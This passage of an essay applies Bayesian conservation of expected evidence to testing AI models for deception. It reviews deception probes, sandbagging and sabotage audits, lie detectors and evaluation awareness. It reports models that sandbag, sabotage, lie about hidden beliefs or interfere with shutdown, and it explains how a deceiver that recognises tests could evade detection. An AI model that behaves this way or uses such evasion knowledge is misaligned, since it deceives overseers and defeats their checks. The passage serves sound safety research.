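Francetich and Kreps (2014), in *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average*, prove that the expected posterior of the true hypothesis is never below its prior, and equals it only if the observation carries no information. They asked many colleagues in economics and statistics departments about this result. None claimed to know it, though none was surprised. The more ardent Bayesians complained that it was unnatural to state, presumably because a reasoner can never average by the true probabilities.

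There is a short way to see why it holds. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by P(Eᵢ|H)/P(Eᵢ) when the result is Eᵢ. If H is true, each result occurs with probability P(Eᵢ|H), so the expected posterior is

P(H) × [P(E₁|H)²/P(E₁) + P(E₂|H)²/P(E₂) + …].

The bracket is the average of the squares of those multipliers, weighted by the reasoner's own P(Eᵢ). With the same weights, the multipliers average to 1. An average of squares is never less than the square of the average, so the bracket is at least 1. For the test with a 60% catch rate, the bracket is 0.36/0.25 + 0.16/0.75, or about 1.653, and multiplying that by 30% gives the 49.6%.

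Evidence can move someone toward the truth on average even if most observations move them away from it. In Francetich and Kreps's example, Alice starts with a 10% probability that her die is loaded, which would make a five come up one time in five instead of one in six. Throwing a five raises that probability to 11.8%, and any other number lowers it to 9.6%. If the die is loaded, her first throw has an 80% chance of lowering the probability. But a five changes it by more than any other number does, so her expected posterior in that case is 10.06%, slightly above where she began.

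The weak test of an AI works in the same way. If the AI is deceptive and the catch rate is 15%, the developers have an 85% chance of getting a clean result and becoming a little less suspicious than they should be. Their expected posterior is still 30.4%. Developers with a deceptive AI and a poor test are therefore the most likely to get a misleading clean result. That is a good reason to improve the test, but a clean result is still evidence against deception.

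Fernandez (2019), in *The Principle of Predicted Improvement*, gives a version that a reasoner can use without knowing the truth. Before making an observation, people should expect the probability they assign to the true hypothesis to rise, or at least not to fall. In the main example, the developers assign 30% to one hypothesis and 70% to the other, so the average probability they expect to be assigning to the truth is 0.3 × 30% + 0.7 × 70%, or 58%. After the test, they expect that average to be 0.3 × 49.6% + 0.7 × 78.4%, or about 70%. They can therefore expect the test to make them more accurate, even though they can't expect it to raise or lower their suspicion.

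People with different priors will disagree about where the evidence will lead. Suppose a colleague trusts the same test but gives an 80% probability that the AI is deceptive. He calculates the probability of a flag as 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10%, or 50%. He therefore expects the developers' probability to move from 30% to 0.5 × 72% + 0.5 × 16%, or 44%, which is closer to his own view. This doesn't break the rule, which concerns a person's expectations about their own beliefs. Someone checking an argument has to avoid combining one person's prior with another's estimate of the chance of a flag.

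With only two hypotheses, if the true one gains probability on average, the false one must lose it. Hart and Rinott (2022) show in *Posterior Probabilities* that with three or more, a false hypothesis can gain on average for a while if its predictions are close enough to those of the true one. This matters when "deceptive" covers more than one kind of AI.

### Where the counting starts

The developers in Jermyn's post had already seen precursors of deception when they looked for deception itself. Whether they end up more suspicious can therefore depend on whether their final belief is compared with the one they held before seeing the precursors or the one they held after.

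Suppose the developers begin with a 20% probability of deception, and that 80% of deceptive AIs and 20% of honest ones show the precursors. The likelihood ratio is 4, so seeing the precursors moves the odds of deception from 1:4 to 1:1, a probability of 50%. The developers then run the test with the 60% catch rate and the 10% false alarm rate, and it finds no deception. That result multiplies the odds by 4/9, which lowers the probability to about 31%.

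Finding no deception lowered the developers' probability that the AI is deceptive by 19 points, from 50% to 31%. They still finish above the 20% they started from because the precursors had already raised it by 30 points. Someone who compares only the first and last figures might wrongly conclude that the clean result made the developers more suspicious.

Laying out all the ways the investigation could have gone makes the accounting clear. For 1,000 AIs, of which 200 are deceptive, it looks like this:

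| What the developers find | Deceptive | Honest | Share deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precursors, then a flag | 96 | 16 | 86% |
| Precursors, then a clean result | 64 | 144 | 31% |
| No precursors | 40 | 640 | 6% |
| All AIs | 200 | 800 | 20% |

The first two rows are both above 20%, so a developer can consistently say at the outset, "if I see precursors, I'll end up more worried whether or not the test catches anything." Finding no precursors would lower her suspicion to 6%, which balances those two rows. Once she has seen precursors, that outcome is ruled out and her belief is 50%. From there, a flag and a clean result must move her belief in opposite directions.

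The opening sentence of Jermyn's post is therefore true on one reading, because precursors together with a clean result can be evidence of deception, compared with knowing nothing about the model. But the sentence says that developers "suspiciously" don't see deception, which implies that the clean result is the reason for suspicion. The arithmetic shows that the reason is the precursors.

The same confusion comes up in conversation. Demski's list of mistakes includes assuming that a person who can't give a reason for a claim must be wrong. If a good reason would have made the claim more credible, the lack of one should make it less credible. But as one of his readers pointed out, the listener has usually already given the claim some credit because the speaker believes it. That rise can be larger than the later fall, so the listener may reasonably end up more convinced than before the conversation.

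All this assumes that the catch rate and the false alarm rate are those for AIs that show the precursors, which may differ from the rates for AIs in general. For example, awareness of being in training could help a deceptive AI pass the test. If the test catches only 15% of such AIs, a clean result lowers the probability of deception from 50% to 48.6%. The precursors would then have raised suspicion and removed most of the reassurance a clean result could give, but the result would still be slight evidence against deception.

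### The proposal that further evidence should change nothing

The reader who objected to Jermyn's opening sentence also suggested a revised claim. Perhaps the precursors should already lead developers to expect deception, and nothing they see afterwards should change their minds. The reader thought this was roughly what Jermyn meant. The revised claim obeys the rule, because if both posteriors equal the prior, so does their average.

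However, a test can leave a belief unchanged only if the likelihood ratio of each result is 1, which makes the test uninformative, or if the belief was already at 0% or 100%, where no likelihood ratio can move it. Neither is true in the example. The developers' belief is at 50% after the precursors, and the test would move it to 86% or 31%.

Some people would apply the repair only to the clean result, staying at 50% if the test found nothing but still going up to 86% if it raised a flag. The chance of a flag is now 35%, so their average probability after the test would be 0.35 × 86% + 0.65 × 50%, or about 62%. If they intend to respond this way, they are already more suspicious than the 50% they report.

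Certainty is hard to justify from precursors alone. Raising the probability from 20% to even 99% would require the precursors to be 396 times as common among deceptive AIs as among honest ones. That seems very unlikely for something like situational awareness, because an honest AI could also know that it is an AI in training. Even at 99%, a clean result from the main test would lower the probability to 97.8%. The developers might not care about such a small change, but clean results from several tests that don't share the same weaknesses would add up to a larger one.

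The case for calling the test uninformative is better. Jermyn himself argues that once models are good enough at deception, developers should stop trusting experiments on their behaviour, whatever the results. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, could have this effect, because a model that knows when to behave well might pass as often as an honest one. The UK government's AI Security Institute calls it a key issue in evaluations of alignment. In its report on Claude Opus 4.6, however, Anthropic says it does not believe the model's deception capabilities "rise to the level of invalidating our evidence". If that is right, the test can't be dismissed as uninformative for this model, and Anthropic's clean result has to be at least some evidence that the model is not deceptive.

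Developers will seldom be sure how well their AI can deceive, so they have to average over the possibilities. Suppose they think that nine in ten deceptive AIs would set off the test only as often as an honest AI does, 10% of the time, and that the test would catch the remaining tenth 60% of the time. The test would then catch 15% of deceptive AIs overall (0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 60%). After the precursors, a clean result would lower the developers' probability that their AI is deceptive from 50% to 48.6%. In a case like this, "further evidence should change nothing" is a good approximation.

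Even where the repair works, it doesn't support the claim it was meant to explain. If the test is uninformative, the developers should still think deception is 50% likely after a clean result, just as they did before the test. They should also stay at 50% after a flag, since an uninformative test flags honest and deceptive AIs equally often.

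## Estimating how often tests catch deception

The examples so far have used invented rates. To apply the check to a real AI, developers have to estimate how often their test flags deceptive AIs and how often it flags honest ones. Doctors can estimate these two rates for a throat swab by comparing its results with a laboratory culture, which shows fairly reliably who has strep. AI developers have no similarly reliable way to tell which AIs are deceptive.

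### What a published rate measures

Many published rates describe how well a detector sorts single answers or transcripts. One common detector is a *probe*, a small classifier that detects signs of deception in a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while producing an answer. The probe scores each answer and flags those that score above a threshold its users choose. Lowering the threshold catches more deception but causes more false alarms.

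The choice of threshold can greatly affect how much deception a test catches. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour in AI agents that use software tools, includes a probe for false statements. When the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the transcripts that contained such statements. At 1%, it caught only 18.9%. If these rates applied to whole AIs, a clean result would lower the 30% prior from the last section to 16% at the 2% threshold, but only to 26% at the 1% threshold.

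But a rate per answer can't be used directly as a rate per AI. Suppose a probe gives a false alarm on 1% of honest answers, and its errors are independent. An honest AI that gives 300 answers then has a 95% chance of triggering at least one false alarm, so developers who act on a single alarm would flag nearly every honest AI. They need a rule for combining many scores into one verdict, and the check requires the catch rate and false alarm rate of that combined procedure.

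Mistakes in setting the threshold can also distort a measured catch rate. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in 2025 that their probes caught at least 96% of lies with a 1% false alarm rate. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work, found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, and got a catch rate of 73.2% after correcting it. A clean result would lower the 30% prior to about 2% with the original catch rate, but only to about 10% with the corrected one.

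### The labelling problem

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that scoring a detector requires examples that can be confidently labeled as deceptive or honest, which researchers currently lack. They focus on *strategic deception*, in which an AI systematically tries to cause a false belief to bring about some outcome. Whether an AI is doing this depends on what it believes and wants, and a transcript may not provide enough evidence to determine either.

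One difficulty is telling whether behaviour that looks deceptive is strategic or a learned reflex. A dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden, could be trying to mislead its owner, or it could have learned only that whining opens the door. Watching what it does when the owner is plainly sceptical would help to decide. Similarly, a model that researchers have trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may not be trying to influence what Alice believes.

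Role-play is another source of doubt. In a scenario from MASK, an honesty benchmark, the model plays a secret service agent who knows of a breach at a facility under the White House. The President asks whether the documents there are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him they were, but it surrounded the answer with stage directions about its posture and unwavering expression. This would count as dishonest under MASK's scoring. Smith and colleagues suspect the model was writing fiction and not trying to fool anyone.

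A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it kept claiming to be Qwen under most questioning, but it readily dropped the MASK characters when they told it to stop role-playing. They conclude that Gemini probably believed it was Qwen. If so, its false statements about its identity were sincere.

Wrong labels can bias both the catch rate and the false alarm rate. Suppose researchers label 100 transcripts deceptive, but 40 of them are role-play. If a detector flags all 40 of those and 30 of the 60 genuine cases, its catch rate will appear to be 70%. Its catch rate for genuine deception is only 50%, and the 40 flags on role-play should count as false alarms.

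Researchers have tried to avoid the problem by taking labels from a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before answering. If the model writes there that it intends to deceive, labelling its answer deceptive is usually correct. But this method labels as honest any deception that the model doesn't spell out, so the catch rate covers only deception that someone could have found by reading the reasoning. Researchers can instead look for statements that the model believes to be false, whatever its intentions. These are easier to produce than strategic deception, but labelling them still requires knowing what the model believes.

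Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can yet test whether detectors trained on simple cases work on strategic deception. They don't claim that the detectors will fail. Developers who accept this argument should treat the catch rate as uncertain rather than zero.

### Planting deception on purpose

Researchers can produce cases with known labels by training a hidden behaviour into some models and asking a separate team to find it.

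*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest of this kind run at the UK's AI Security Institute. Sandbagging means concealing an ability during a test. One team prepared five models, two of which performed below their ability on some evaluations. The testers spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes. In a second phase, they had 80 more hours and could also train the models.

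*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's test of its own procedure for auditing models before release. The researchers trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, without training them to hide it, and added two benign models. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a human auditor had two hours to judge all five models from the agent's reports and transcripts.

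The largest of the three studies, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), covers 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers had trained the models not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, ending each run with ten guesses about what the model was hiding. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

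| Study | Hidden behaviour found | Benign models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues, first phase | 1 of 2 models | 3 of 3 |
| Taylor and colleagues, second phase | 1 of 2 models | 2 of 3 |
| Treutlein and colleagues, human with agent | 3 of 3 models | 0 of 2 |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, basic chat tools | 35.5% of runs | None in the study |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, best added tool | 58.0% of runs | None in the study |

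In the first phase of the sandbagging contest, the only model the testers said they were confident in deploying was a sandbagger. If the true rates were those in the table, the test would flag honest AIs more often than deceptive ones, and a clean result would be evidence of deception. But Taylor and colleagues say they had too few models to estimate rates. The team that prepared the models had also given some of the benign ones odd habits to provoke false alarms.

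The Anthropic result is encouraging, but its sample is just as small. A test with a catch rate of only 37% would find all three saboteurs about one time in twenty, and a test with a false alarm rate of 50% would clear both benign models one time in four. Laplace's rule of succession, a traditional way to estimate rates from small counts, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each set of results. It gives a catch rate of 4/5 and a false alarm rate of 1/4. With these rates, a clean result would lower the probability of deception from the 30% prior to about 10%.

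These rates are for the human and the agent working together. The agent's own report and scores pointed to only one of the three saboteurs. It had usually noticed the sabotage in individual transcripts, but it lost this evidence when summarising thousands of them. A developer who ran the agent without the human would need to assume a lower catch rate.

Sheshadri and colleagues had enough runs to estimate a fairly stable success rate, but not a false alarm rate, because every model they tested was hiding something. An agent that must make ten guesses will make them about an honest model too. The results also suggested that some tools could produce false alarms. When the researchers altered the models' activations to increase honesty, the models often admitted to faults they didn't have. The agent then followed these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%.

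### Detecting lies about planted beliefs

Cooney and colleagues tested whether lie detectors work on models trained to lie. They prepared 13 such models and checked each one's chain of thought to confirm that it held the belief it was hiding. For example, one model stated in its reasoning that the user was female and used this to choose the right French word endings, but it denied knowing the user's gender when the user asked directly.

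They report *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. A detector that guesses at random scores 0.5. Doubling the score and subtracting 1 gives the gap between the catch rate and the false alarm rate. The test in the 30% example scores 0.75, so its gap is 50 percentage points.

Three of their four detectors relied on activations or on the probabilities the model gave to particular words. On models merely prompted to lie, their median scores were between 0.81 and 0.85. On the trained models, the scores fell to between 0.50 and 0.65, so even the best detector's catch rate was only about 30 points above its false alarm rate. If its false alarm rate were 10%, its catch rate would be 40%, and a clean result would lower the 30% prior only to 22%. An AI judge that read the chain of thought scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because the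 researchers had chosen models whose hidden beliefs appeared there.

Later in 2026, FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, reported a better result. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained larger probes on 163,016 transcripts. They then compared two models that both denied having the same hidden goal, though only one of them had it. The researchers removed the chain of thought, so the visible text contained no clue to which model was lying. The probe caught 94% of the false denials and wrongly flagged 3% of the true ones.

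With those rates, a clean result would lower the 30% prior to under 3%. Hollinsworth and colleagues got these rates in the setting where Cooney and colleagues had found probes ineffective, so a catch rate from one generation of detectors can be badly out of date for the next. However, the probe was tested on denials of a particular goal, so developers who don't know what their AI might be hiding would have to think of the right question before the 94% catch rate applied.

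### Why these rates may not carry over

Developers worry about AI that becomes deceptive without anyone planning it. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that training a model in one narrow behaviour changes a small, recognisable part of it, which may make it easier to audit than a model with more diffuse faults. The auditor in Treutlein and colleagues' study also had an easier task because the saboteurs sabotaged some coding work unrelated to Anthropic as well, which gave the auditor more chances to notice.

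Checking the labels can make the sample too easy. Cooney and colleagues point out that showing a model holds a hidden belief is already a form of lie detection. If researchers use only verified lies, they can therefore study only those that some method has exposed. A catch rate measured on that sample leaves out the lies that no method can find.

Other differences could make the measured catch rate too low. Taylor and colleagues note that their models came from people trying to defeat the testers, and that accidental sandbagging might be easier to detect, especially if the model reasoned about it in writing. Models built to lie may also not actually be lying. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven earlier families of such models and found limited evidence that they held the beliefs they were supposedly hiding. If a detector reports no deception in a model with no hidden belief, it is correct,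 but the researchers will record a miss.

So it isn't clear whether to adjust the published figures up or down. Developers can run the check with several plausible catch rates and see how much the conclusion changes.

### False alarms and human motives

False alarm rates depend on which honest behaviour researchers include. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that studies describing AI failures in terms of human motives often claim more than their evidence supports. In one study they cite, models interfered with a mechanism for shutting them down. The study's researchers described this as self-preservation, but later work traced much of it to ambiguous instructions and incentives to finish the task.

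To see whether probes respond to an intention to deceive, Gupta and colleagues tested two of Goldowsky-Dill's probes on false statements that weren't meant to fool anyone. The probes wrongly flagged as deceptive 87% to 100% of answers in which the model was being sarcastic, playing a game of "wrong answers only" or reciting a line as an actor. When the model was translating or paraphrasing someone else's lie, the false alarm rates were below 36%. When it spoke as a medieval peasant, one probe flagged 96% of the answers and the other flagged 4%.

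Other probes may not be so easily misled. Both of these ran on one model, Llama 3.3 70B, and Gupta and colleagues say the results may not apply to other designs. But a 1% false alarm rate measured on ordinary conversation could be far too low for an AI that sometimes jokes or plays a role. If 5% of its honest answers were jokes or role-play, and the probe flagged 90% of those and 1% of the rest, the overall false alarm rate would be about 5.5%.

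Poor test scenarios can cause similar errors. Gupta and colleagues examined DeceptionBench, a set of 150 scenarios, and found that in 27 of them at least one version of the prompt left out a fact the model needed. One scenario asks the model to give a tax auditor a client's certificate for a $50,000 donation. The client never made the donation, but only the grader has that information. A model that presents the certificate may look deceptive when it is only relying on the information in the prompt.

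False alarms make clean results less informative too. If the test in the 30% example flagged half of all honest AIs instead of a tenth, a clean result would lower the probability of deception only to about 26%, because honest and deceptive AIs would pass at more similar rates.

Gupta and colleagues accept that a worrying pattern of behaviour can justify monitoring a model and investigating further, even when nobody knows the cause. But they object to reporting the pattern as if it already established a motive.

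### When a model recognises the test

All these catch rates would be lower if deceptive AIs could tell when they were being tested. There is some evidence that models can recognise test material. Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether various prompts looked like ones from real use. The larger and newer models generally found most of the MASK prompts unconvincing, and all but one of the models rated most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts from real users. When asked to guess the job of a prompt's author, Gemini 2.5 Pro very often named an AI safety researcher or an engineer for the MASK prompts, but seldom did so for the real ones.

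Smith and colleagues acknowledge that asking a model whether it is being tested may suggest the idea to it. Their results therefore show that models can recognise a test when asked, but not how often they do so unprompted. Counting how often models mention a test in their chain of thought avoids this problem but misses any recognition they don't write down.

Suppose that, in the 30% example, half of deceptive AIs recognise the test and so trigger it only as often as honest ones do. The catch rate is then the average of 60% and 10%, or 35%, and a clean result lowers the probability of deception from 30% to about 24% instead of 16%.

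The calculation needs a figure for how often deceptive AIs recognise tests. A rate measured on models in general can't be used directly, because an honest AI that recognises a test has no reason to behave differently. The planted cases don't supply the figure either. Treutlein and colleagues list saboteurs that notice when they are being tested among the cases that future work should cover.

### Repeating the test

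Developers might hope to make up for a mediocre catch rate by testing many times. Suppose they run the test with the 60% catch rate and the 10% false alarm rate ten times, and every result is clean. If the results are independent, meaning that one result doesn't affect the chance of the next once we know whether the AI is deceptive, each clean result multiplies the odds of deception by 4/9. The prior odds are 3 to 7, so the final odds are

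3/7 × (4/9)¹⁰ ≈ 0.00013,

which is a probability of about 0.01%.

Repeating tests also produces false alarms. An honest AI has only a 35% chance of passing all ten, so developers should count the flags, not just check whether there were any. Learning only that there was at least one flag would raise the probability of deception from 30% to about 40%, but learning that there was exactly one would lower it to under 0.2%, because a deceptive AI would set off six on average.

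Such confidence depends heavily on independence, which is hard to believe in here. If an AI passed the first test because it recognised it, it will probably recognise the second. Suppose that the test flags a quarter of deceptive AIs no more often than honest ones. To keep the overall catch rate at 60%, suppose also that it catches about 77% of the others. The first clean result then has the same effect as before, but later ones do much less:

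| Clean results in a row | If results are independent | If the test can't distinguish a quarter of deceptive AIs from honest ones |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 7.8% | 11.4% |
| 3 | 3.6% | 10.1% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 9.7% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 9.7% |

If 300 of 1,000 AIs are deceptive and the test can't distinguish 75 of those from the 700 honest ones, no number of clean results can bring the probability that an AI is deceptive below 75/775, or about 9.7%. Repeated testing will eventually flag nearly all of the other 225 far more often than it would flag an honest AI, but it leaves the ratio of 75 to 700 unchanged.

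The same limit applies to developers who have a single AI and aren't sure that their test works. If they think that, were their AI deceptive, there would be a one in four chance of the test being useless against it, their estimated probability of deception shouldn't fall below 9.7%, however many clean results they get. They might doubt the test because of evaluation awareness, or because planted deception differs from real deception. A 60% catch rate that averages over such doubts is good enough for interpreting one clean result, but it makes ten look far more reassuring than they are.

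Sheshadri and colleagues provide evidence that audits fail repeatedly on the same models. With basic chat tools, their agent identified a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but on one model with a planted scepticism about AI regulation, it succeeded in only 1 of 16. The average success rate of 35.5% is therefore a poor estimate for either case.

Switching to a different method can help when repeating the same one doesn't. With other tools, the agent identified the scepticism about regulation in 14 or 15 of 16 runs. In the example with the 9.7% limit, a new test might catch 60% of the remaining deceptive AIs, with the same 10% false alarm rate. One clean result from that test would lower the probability of deception to about 4.5%. But different methods can share a weakness. On the group of models that Sheshadri and colleagues found hardest to audit, no added tool improved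 the agent's success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points.

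## Finding the fault when both results seem to point to deception

A developer who believes that either a flag or a clean result would raise the probability of deception has made a mistake, but the arithmetic alone doesn't show where. In the comments under Jermyn's post, a few readers identified one common cause.

### The exchange in the comments

A reader writing as localdeity objected that opposite results can't both be evidence for deception. Another reader, Ben, replied that localdeity had considered only two possibilities when there are three. An AI might be completely honest, partly effective at deception or very adept at it. If developers see no signs of deception, they can rule out the partly effective deceiver, and this could make the very adept one more probable.

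A third reader, TurnTrout, didn't think this answered the objection. Ben had listed three hypotheses, but there were still only two results, because developers either think they have seen deception or they don't. TurnTrout had tried some made-up numbers, found what localdeity had predicted, and asked for a counterexample. It would need a prior for each kind of AI and the probability that each kind would show no deception, chosen so that the posterior rose whichever result occurred.

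Nobody can supply such numbers, because the proof of the rule works for any hypothesis, however many others are on the list. The expected change is zero whether H is "this AI is a very adept deceiver" or "this AI is a deceiver of some kind". The reply to TurnTrout gave a toy example that obeys the rule and shows why Ben's point had seemed to conflict with it.

### Three kinds of AI

A *clumsy deceiver* is a deceptive AI that the test would catch, and a *skilled deceiver* is one that it would miss. Suppose the AI is equally likely to be honest, a clumsy deceiver or a skilled deceiver, and the test never flags an honest AI. The probability of a flag is then 1/3, and that of a clean result is 2/3.

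| Hypothesis | Prior | After a flag | After a clean result | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1/3 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Clumsy deceiver | 1/3 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Skilled deceiver | 1/3 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Deceiver of either kind | 2/3 | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |

The average probability of a skilled deceiver is 1/3 × 0 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, and the average probability of deception of either kind is 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3. Both averages equal the prior probabilities.

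Ben was therefore right that a clean result makes a skilled deceiver more probable, and localdeity was right that it makes deception less probable. These claims don't conflict because they are about different hypotheses. Conservation of expected evidence seems violated when someone takes the rise after a flag from the bottom row and the rise after a clean result from the row above it, then calls both a rise in "deception". In the row for the skilled deceiver, a flag lowers the probability to zero.

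TurnTrout was right that adding hypotheses can't make both results evidence of deception. Ben's three kinds of AI were still worth listing, because they show what someone who claims otherwise might have in mind.

The clean result also doesn't distinguish a skilled deceiver from an honest AI. Both were certain to pass, so the odds between them stay at 1 to 1. The skilled deceiver becomes more probable only because the result rules out the clumsy one, and the honest AI becomes more probable by the same amount. A developer who announces that the clean result has made skilled deception more likely should add that it has made honesty more likely too.

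The same thing happens with other priors. Let h, c and s be the prior probabilities of an honest AI, a clumsy deceiver and a skilled deceiver. A clean result rules out a clumsy deceiver, so c is split between the other two hypotheses in proportion to their priors. The probability of a skilled deceiver rises by c × s/(s + h), and the probability of an honest AI rises by c × h/(s + h). The total probability of deception therefore falls by c × h/(s + h). As long as the developer thought an honest AI and a clumsy deceiver were both possible, a clean result from this test must lower the probability of deception.

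If the test falsely flagged 10% of honest AIs, a clean result would be weak evidence for a skilled deceiver over an honest AI, moving the odds from 1:1 to 10:9. The probability of deception as a whole would still fall from 67% to 53%.

Hart and Rinott found that a false hypothesis can gain probability on average, and this test is an extreme case. If the AI is honest, the test always comes back clean, so the false hypothesis that it is a skilled deceiver always rises in probability from 1/3 to 1/2. The probability that it is honest rises by the same amount, so the developers still end up closer to the truth. But someone who tracked only the probability of a skilled deceiver would become more suspicious after testing an honest AI.

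Doctors handle the same pattern without confusion. Suppose a patient with a sore throat has a 20% chance of strep, a 50% chance of a virus and a 30% chance of an allergy, and that the swab has the rates given earlier. A negative swab raises the probability of a virus from 50% to 61% but lowers the probability of an infection (strep or a virus) from 70% to 63%. No doctor would call the negative swab evidence of infection, because strep and viruses have familiar, separate names, which the different kinds of deception lack.

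The toy example's author conceded that Jermyn's opening sentence, taken alone, breaks the rule because it uses one word for both kinds of deceiver, but thought the rest of the post was about whether developers are facing a skilled deceiver, which is what they care about. That seems a fair reading. It makes the opening claim consistent, though much less alarming than it sounds, because the clean result supports honesty just as strongly. A skilled deceiver may also be far more dangerous than a clumsy one, but that doesn't make it more probable.

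### A kind of AI that was not on the list

In the toy example, the skilled deceiver was on the list from the start, but developers may think of that possibility only when they see a clean result.

A developer considers only two possibilities, an honest AI and a clumsy deceiver, and gives each a 50% probability. Her test never flags an honest AI and catches 90% of clumsy deceivers, which makes it slightly less reliable than the test in the toy example. A clean result should lower the probability of deception to 0.05/0.55, or 9%. She rejects this figure because she thinks any AI worth worrying about would pass. She would instead put the probability of deception at about 76% after a clean result and 100% after a flag. Both figures are above her prior of 50%, which violates conservation of expected evidence.

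Her 76% isn't absurd, but she reached it by imagining a kind of AI that her prior left out. Suppose she adds a skilled deceiver that the test never catches, and changes her priors to 20% for an honest AI, 20% for a clumsy deceiver and 60% for a skilled one.

| Hypothesis | Old prior | Old list, after a clean result | New prior | New list, after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 50% | 90.9% | 20% | 24.4% |
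| Clumsy deceiver | 50% | 9.1% | 20% | 2.4% |
| Skilled deceiver | Not listed | Not listed | 60% | 73.2% |
| Deceiver of either kind | 50% | 9.1% | 80% | 75.6% |

With the new list, the probability of a flag is 18% and the average is 0.18 × 100% + 0.82 × 75.6%, or 80%. The clean result therefore lowered the probability of deception by about 4 points, from 80% to 76%. It looks like a rise only if she compares the 76% with her old prior of 50%. The increase from 50% to 80% came entirely from changing the list, which she could have done before running the test.

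The size of the increase depends entirely on how likely she thinks it is that the AI is a skilled deceiver. The next table divides the remaining probability equally between the honest AI and the clumsy deceiver.

| Prior for a skilled deceiver | Deception before the test | After a clean result | After a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 9% | 100% |
| 10% | 55% | 24% | 100% |
| 30% | 65% | 49% | 100% |
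| 60% | 80% | 76% | 100% |

A clean result lowers suspicion in every row. But even a 10% prior for a skilled deceiver more than doubles the final probability compared with the old list. The developer was right to distrust the 9%, but she mistakenly thought that the test had raised her suspicion.

Her 60% prior also largely settles the matter in advance, because repeated clean results from this test can't bring the probability of deception below 60/80, or 75%. In the earlier example, the lower limit was 9.7%. If a colleague thinks 76% is too high, the two of them should therefore argue about the reasons for the 60%.

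If the new hypothesis occurs to her only after the test, she can easily make another mistake, which is to count the clean result twice. She would do this if she gave a skilled deceiver 60% because the AI passed, and then raised that to 73% because the AI passed. To avoid this, she has to decide whether 60% is her estimate from before or after the clean result. If it is from before, the clean result raises it to 73%, and the probability of deception is 76%. If it already takes the clean result into account, it stays at 60%, and the probability of deception is only 64%.

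### Why the rule does not cover a change of list

The theorem applies to a single set of probabilities. When the developer adds a skilled deceiver, she replaces that set with another. Her 50% and her 76% belong to different sets, so the theorem doesn't relate them.

She also couldn't have treated her own change of mind as one more possible result. To calculate what she would believe after thinking of a skilled deceiver, she would have needed to give that possibility a probability, and she couldn't because she hadn't thought of it yet. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, distinguish this change, which philosophers call *awareness growth*, from ordinary learning. Someone who learns that a statement is true adjusts their probabilities within a fixed set of possibilities, but someone who thinks of a new possibility changes the set.

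A theorem in *Superconditioning* (Huttegger, 2024) shows more exactly what a violation implies when the list stays the same. Huttegger asks when a change of belief could have come from learning something, even if the person can't say what they learned. For instance, someone in a dimly lit room may become more confident about the colour of a chair without being able to state the evidence. He proves that such a change can be represented as learning if and only if some weighted average of the possible posteriors equals the prior. The weights must lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, and the same weights must work for every possibility on the list.

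The proof in one direction is the usual derivation of the rule. For the other direction, Huttegger splits each possibility into several, one for each posterior the person might reach. In the AI case, "honest" would become "honest, and I end up with the first set of beliefs", "honest, and I end up with the second" and so on. He weights each new possibility by multiplying the weight of its posterior by the probability that posterior assigns to the AI being honest. In this larger set, moving to a given posterior is the same as learning that the actual case is one of those that include it.

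These weights don't have to be the person's own estimates of how likely each result is, so we can separate two degrees of error. The manager in the earlier example had a 70% prior and expected to end up at either 40% or 90%. Her numbers were inconsistent because she gave setbacks a 90% chance, and a 40% chance would have fixed them. The developer who starts at 50% and expects to end up at 76% or 100% has a more serious error. No weights can fix it, because any average of two numbers above 50% is also above 50%. She must change her prior, her posteriors or what she means by deception.

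When there are three hypotheses, a set of beliefs can pass the check for each one separately and still fail. In the toy example, where each prior is 1/3, suppose a developer finds a clean result slightly sinister. She says it would leave a 60% chance of a skilled deceiver and a 40% chance of an honest AI, while a flag would make her certain that the AI is a clumsy deceiver. Each prior lies between its two posteriors, so each hypothesis passes the check. But for the posteriors to average to the prior, the overall chance of a clean result would have to be 83% under the figures for the honest AI, 67% under those for the clumsy deceiver and 56% under those for the skilled one. No single chance works for all three, so nothing she could have learned would justify these beliefs.

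Huttegger concludes that a change in belief that can't be represented as learning is irrational, at least to a first approximation. But his theorem assumes a fixed list of possibilities, so this conclusion doesn't cover someone who has just thought of a new one. It applies to a developer who had considered a skilled deceiver and given it a probability of exactly zero, because no evidence could then raise that probability. If she later moves to 60%, she is admitting that the zero was a mistake.

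### What should happen to the old probabilities

The rule doesn't cover how the developer should move from her old list to the new one, so philosophers and economists have looked for a principle that does.

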